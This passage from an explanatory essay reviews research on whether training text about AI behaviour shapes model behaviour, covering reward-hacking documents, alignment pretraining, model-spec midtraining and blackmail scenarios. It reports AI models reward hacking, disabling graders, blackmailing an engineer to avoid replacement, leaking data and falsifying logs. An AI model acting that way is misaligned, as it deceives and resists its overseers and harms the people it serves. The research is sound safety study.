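where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of hits in the two halves. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If publication raises the share from 50% to 53%, this becomes

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2491) / 0.0009 ≈ 4,350,

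so the experiment needs about 4,400 questions in each half. A ten-point effect would need only about 385 in each, but a one-point effect would need about 39,000.

Metaculus runs three main bot tournaments a year, with 300 to 500 questions each. At that rate, collecting 8,800 questions would take six to ten years. Automated systems can generate questions much faster, but the experiment needs questions about events that readers can change. Questions about tomorrow's temperature, for example, would produce a null result because readers can't affect the weather by acting on a forecast.

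Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm a new strain of mpox, and one outbreak could have settled many of those questions. Metaculus proposed weights under which 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as roughly six. A forecast about one country might also affect its neighbours, so the experimenters should publish or seal each group of related forecasts as a unit.

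The bot's maker must withhold sealed forecasts even from customers and must not trade on them. Other bots would still publish their own forecasts, and if these are similar, the experiment measures only the effect of adding one more. In that case, AI forecasts as a whole could have a large influence even if the measured difference were zero.

Simulated worlds avoid some of these difficulties. The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to study forecasts of cause and effect, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again. They could show the players a forecast in one replay and hide it in another. With thousands of replays, they could measure the forecast's effect precisely, though only for those players and that game.

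A difference between the published and sealed halves would show that the forecasts influence events. It wouldn't show that the bot chose them for that influence, because the draw happens after the bot has answered. To test that, the experimenters would have to vary what they tell the bot beforehand about publication and its readers, as in the mirrored bank test. They could compare the answers without waiting for any events.

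Any difference would have to be larger than the normal variation between repeated runs. If the answers stayed the same but published forecasts still came true more often than unpublished ones, the forecasts would be influencing events without the bot having chosen them for that effect.

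## Training text that describes how AI behaves

A forecasting bot can affect an event only if somebody reads its forecast and acts on it. When a language model runs as an AI assistant, it predicts what the assistant will say next, and the predicted words become the assistant's words, so the prediction affects the outcome even if nobody reads it. If the model has learned from its training text that AI assistants deceive people, it may deceive people itself.

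### A prediction that is also an action

Suppose a company connects a pretrained model to an email account, using a prompt that describes the model as an AI assistant. The inbox contains a message about an engineer's plan to replace the assistant. If the model gives a 30% probability to continuations in which the assistant threatens the engineer, and the software samples the next words from the model's probabilities, the assistant will threaten the engineer 30% of the time.

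In the notation used for the bank, f(p) = p. A forecast of 30% would be accurate, but so would 1% or 99%, so accuracy does not determine the forecast. A predictor that chose among fixed points by their scores would favour forecasts near 0% or 100%, but pretraining scores a model only on text that already exists. The forecast therefore depends on the training text, which people wrote mostly without meaning to forecast anything.

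In the simplest version of this mechanism, the model matches frequencies. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 scenes in which an AI learns that its owners will replace it, and the AI resists in 400 of them. The model gives resistance a probability of 40%. Adding 3,000 scenes in which the AI accepts the decision would lower this to 10%, and adding 3,000 scenes of resistance instead would raise it to 85%. If the developer deleted all the scenes, the model's prediction would depend on other material, such as stories about employees who lose their jobs.

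Real networks also generalise from statements to actions. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. Training on an article that claims AI systems cheat on programming tests might make a model more likely to cheat on one, even if the article contains no code.

This account fits a freshly pretrained model best. Post-training teaches the assistant how to behave and may also weaken the link between the assistant and the AIs described in the training text.

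### Turner's hypothesis and an early experiment

The term "self-fulfilling misalignment" comes from Alex Turner, who also raised the objection about oracles hacking their scoring program. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), which he published under his forum name, argues that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about AI systems with bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale, and an AI company to then try the best ones on a large scale. But Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling the effect "pretty hypothetical".

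In the comments on Turner's post, some readers doubted that the training text would matter for long, because a sufficiently capable system would discover on its own that deception is useful. Turner replied that they had missed his point. He worried that text such as "AI deceives" would make an AI deceive, and was not trying to keep models ignorant of deception. Another reader noted that a model can learn about self-preservation without stories about AI.

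In January 2025, some weeks before Turner's post, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published a preliminary experiment on this kind of influence, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The team had a language model write two collections of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. In one collection Claude often reward hacks, and in the other it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no examples of it.

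Hu and colleagues further trained several pretrained models on one collection or the other, using 150 million tokens (words or word fragments) from the first and 92 million from the second. They then gave the models tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a persuasive phone review that would score better if it played down the phone's faults. The table shows how often two of the models reward hacked and how often they reasoned about getting a high reward.

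| Measure | Model | Before | After "Claude often does" | After "Claude never does" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking | Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward | XL | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward | Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Reward hacking changed in the direction the documents described. The two collections mentioned reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so familiarity with the subject cannot explain their different effects. But both collections made the models reason about reward more often, even the one in which Claude never cheats. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of those documents said that serving the user is the best way to maximise reward. Two smaller models in the study only partly fitted the pattern.

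Realistic post-training removed the most worrying effects. Before post-training, the Haiku model trained on the "often" documents tried to disable the program that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without extra documents. Afterwards, the rate fell to zero or statistically close to zero. Milder effects, such as telling users what they wanted to hear about politics, sometimes remained but were much weaker.

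Hu and colleagues also took models that had already had some post-training and put them in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat, but those that had earlier trained on the "often" documents ended up seeking reward considerably more. The documents may have left a tendency that later training could bring out, even though the models had shown little sign of it before.

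The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts in *Against misalignment as self fulfilling* that such effects can occur but doubts that they drive much real behaviour. It points out that Hu and colleagues added their documents in a separate training step, which gave the documents far more influence than they would have had in the middle of a huge pretraining collection. It also notes that even simple post-training mostly removed the tendency to reward hack.

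### Four versions of the web

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) addressed the first of these objections by putting the documents into pretraining. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model was trained on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, and only the material related to AI differed between them.

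The team trained the unfiltered model on ordinary web text. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed text that discussed AI or portrayed other intelligent non-human beings negatively. This was about 9% of the pretraining text, and the team replaced it by repeating other documents. The remaining two models received the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and film summaries. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

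The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from material on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it goes against what the AI's developers intend. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

The researchers generated documents describing AI systems in situations like those in the questions. Each set had about 2,800 documents per question for 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, and none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

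| Training text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. They lowered misaligned choices by 36 points on the article questions and by 34 points on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised what to do in particular situations. But the two groups of questions are still alike, because the same language model wrote both in the same format and both cover familiar AI safety topics such as deception and the pursuit of power.

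The documents about badly behaved AI had surprisingly little effect. They raised misaligned choices by six points on the article questions and made no difference on the textbook questions. If the model simply matched frequencies, thousands of documents per question in which the AI takes the misaligned action should have pushed the rate far above 50%. The researchers presented the two options in both orders, so a model that ignored the content of the answers would score 50%. A rate of 51% therefore gives little sign that the model expects AI systems to misbehave, though the average could hide strong expectations in opposite directions on different questions.

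One possible reason is that every document explained why the AI had rejected the other action, so even the stories of bad behaviour described the good alternative. The model may also have favoured answers that sound acceptable for reasons unrelated to AI. Tice and colleagues could do only one training run per condition, and their error bars cover variation in prompt wording but not between runs. The six-point increase could be partly chance, but the fall from 45% to 9% is much harder to explain that way.

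Filtering gives the only direct evidence about the effect of text that people had written for other purposes. The filtered model's rate of misaligned choices was 14 points lower than the unfiltered model's on the article questions and 18 points lower on the textbook questions, and neither model had trained on the synthetic documents. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, favourable or not. The filtered model may have chosen differently because it had trained on fewer descriptions of bad AIs, or because it had learned less about why an AI might deceive its developers. A filter that removed only unfavourable portrayals would separate these explanations better.

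### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which included 2.15 million example conversations. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, and the model with added stories of good behaviour did so 9% of the time. This post-training was less likely to close the gap than a company's would be, because its safety examples dealt mainly with harmful user requests rather than with an AI pursuing power. It also left out the reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming that developers now use heavily.

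After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. If the stories had acted only as a self-fulfilling prophecy, it should have chosen them more often. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on many examples of undesirable behaviour early on may make it easier for post-training to target that behaviour. On this view, a model has to represent deception clearly before training can teach the model to avoid it.

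Timing complicates this explanation. When the team added the stories of bad behaviour only near the end of the model's initial training, the increase in misaligned choices did persist after post-training. Stories of good behaviour also reduced misaligned choices when added late. Among finished models, the one that received these stories throughout initial training chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that received them only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The extra text lowered the models' average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

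### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment from March 2026 with the same synthetic documents and a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that the company released in 2025. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. They left out safety training so that it would not hide any effect of the stories.

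As expected, the model trained on good behaviour did best on the two-choice questions, followed by the untreated model and then the model trained on bad behaviour. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

OpenAI's researchers then ran seven tests of chat behaviour. One used excerpts from real ChatGPT conversations that tended to elicit deception, and another gave the model a chance to blackmail someone who was about to replace it. The two copies trained on stories scored similarly on five tests. The copy trained on stories of good behaviour did better on the blackmail test, but the copy trained on stories of bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the untreated copy on all seven tests.

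In the last tests, the models acted as agents. In some, a model could secretly break rules or falsify a log. In others, it received a programming problem that it could pass only by cheating. The three copies' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

The researchers suggested that both kinds of story may make concepts of alignment failure more prominent in the model's processing, so reinforcement learning can teach good behaviour more efficiently. They also considered the less welcome possibility that a model trained on many stories about AI safety might behave well because it is better at recognising safety tests.

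A member of the team that made the original dataset replied that the differences had persisted through heavy reinforcement learning on the two-choice questions, and that the stories of good behaviour had also helped on a few agent tests on similar subjects. The team had made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and hoped that better documents would have a larger effect. But the team member agreed that most of the effect seemed to come from making the concepts salient rather than from giving the model a character.

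OpenAI's researchers also acknowledged that 340 million tokens may have been too few. But Tice and colleagues got large effects from about 500 million tokens added only during midtraining, so the amount of text alone probably does not explain the difference. OpenAI used a larger model, much more reinforcement learning, and tests that were less similar to the stories.

### Describing the assistant a developer wants

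Anthropic has had better results with documents that explain how its models should behave and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a "model spec", a written statement of a model's intended values and conduct, and then did ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations.

The first experiment was a toy case with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model. One copy trained on documents saying that it prefers certain cheeses because they are affordable, and the other on documents saying that it prefers the same cheeses because they are American. Both then trained on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy also preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations fit either motive,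 and the documents influenced which one each model adopted.

Li and colleagues then tested two larger models in scenarios where the model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. Training on documents about a suitable spec and then on example conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations came close to these reductions on their own. When trained on a very large number of conversations that included written reasoning, one of the models did about as well without the documents.

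*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a similar fictional scenario. The models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, with no examples of them using tools as agents. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that, in situations this training didn't cover, the models continued the scenario as a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories.

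Two of their experiments support this account. In a scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that post-training had improved the behaviour of the Claude character more than the model's expectations about AIs in general. They also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of Claude's values) and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning that targeted harmful behaviour.

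According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic then said publicly that it believed the blackmail had come from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The experiments support this only indirectly. They show that favourable text can reduce blackmail, but the model might have learned to blackmail from thrillers about people. To show that unfavourable text about AI was the source, Anthropic would have to train the model again without that text, as Tice and colleagues did with a much smaller model.

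The experiment also leaves open which property of the stories mattered, because it compared models trained on the stories with models that weren't. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked. Stories about kind and ethical people might have worked too.

### A few contrary examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later training can override the effect of such documents. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. In one set of documents, the dispatchers follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, and in another they choose the cheapest crew. The charter is fictional, so a model could not have learned about it in pretraining.

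Their largest model had about 110 billion parameters. One copy trained on 190 million tokens of the charter documents and another on the same amount of the cost documents, each mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Both copies then trained on the same 8,192 example assignments, in which the fairest crew under the charter was also the cheapest. In new cases where the two motives conflicted, the copy trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the copy trained on the cost documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Since the examples were identical, the descriptions had determined the motive, as in the cheese experiment.

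The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. In conversation, however, the first model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. The two-choice questions, which measure what a model selects when asked, may therefore not predict what it does in the middle of a task.

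Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another model, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 points when training used example answers, but by only 8 points when training rewarded correct assignments and the model answered without written reasoning. When it reasoned in writing, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

When the example assignments illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses, training on the charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. They ran most conditions only once and acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

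These results make training text look less useful as a safety measure, but also less dangerous. If a few contrary examples can override a description of good conduct, they can probably override a description of bad conduct too. The danger would then lie mainly in situations that the post-training examples don't cover. Kutasov and colleagues think such a gap led to the blackmail.

### Prophecy, familiarity or similar questions

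If training text about AI acts as a self-fulfilling prophecy, it should change a model's behaviour in the direction it describes. If the effect comes from familiarity with the concepts, stories of good and bad AI should have similar effects. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment has to keep the subject the same and reverse the behaviour described. The cheese experiment doesn't do this, because its documents about affordability also make affordability a more familiar reason for choosing things. A better comparison would use documents in which the assistant knows all about affordability and dislikes it. The charter experiment has the same weakness, since its documents about cost-cutting dispatchers also draw attention to cost.

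The studies by Hu, Tice and OpenAI compare text describing a behaviour with text describing its opposite. Before post-training, the two kinds of text moved reward hacking in opposite directions in Hu's more capable models, and Tice's models differed by 42 points on the article questions. Familiarity cannot explain these differences, so the self-fulfilling effect is real at this stage. After post-training, familiarity explains more of the results. Tice's model trained on stories of bad behaviour behaved better than the unfiltered model, and in OpenAI's chat tests both kinds of story helped or made no difference.

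The effect also depends heavily on how similar the test is to the training documents. In OpenAI's experiment, the gap between the two kinds of story was clearest on questions that matched the documents, smaller on the textbook questions, and absent on average when the model acted as an agent. Anthropic's stories are the best evidence of a wider effect, since they didn't mention blackmail but still reduced it. But there was no matching set of stories about badly behaved AI, so it is unclear whether the model behaved better because the stories described AI that way or because they made it more familiar with ethical reasoning.

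The evidence therefore supports a limited form of Turner's hypothesis. Text about AI can shift a model's behaviour towards what the text describes, most reliably before post-training and in situations like those in the text. Nobody has shown that existing fiction and commentary about dangerous AI caused a deployed assistant to misbehave.

### Whether to remove the text

Even if the effect turned out to be strong, developers would not have to remove everything people have written about dangerous AI from the training data. In the study by Tice and colleagues, adding favourable documents to unfiltered text worked much better than filtering. Filtering also has drawbacks, because a model that knows little about deception by AI systems would be less useful for research on preventing it and less able to advise people about the risks.

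Some readers of Turner's post worried that people would use his argument to blame those who warn about AI. In a notice he added to the post, Turner wrote that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would hardly change a training set of trillions of tokens. One reader argued that writing about misaligned AI could have been a mistake only if human text were otherwise very safe to train on and this one subject made it dangerous. Even then, the reader added, developers would have had to deal with such text whether or not researchers wrote more of it, because *2001: A Space Odyssey* already existed.
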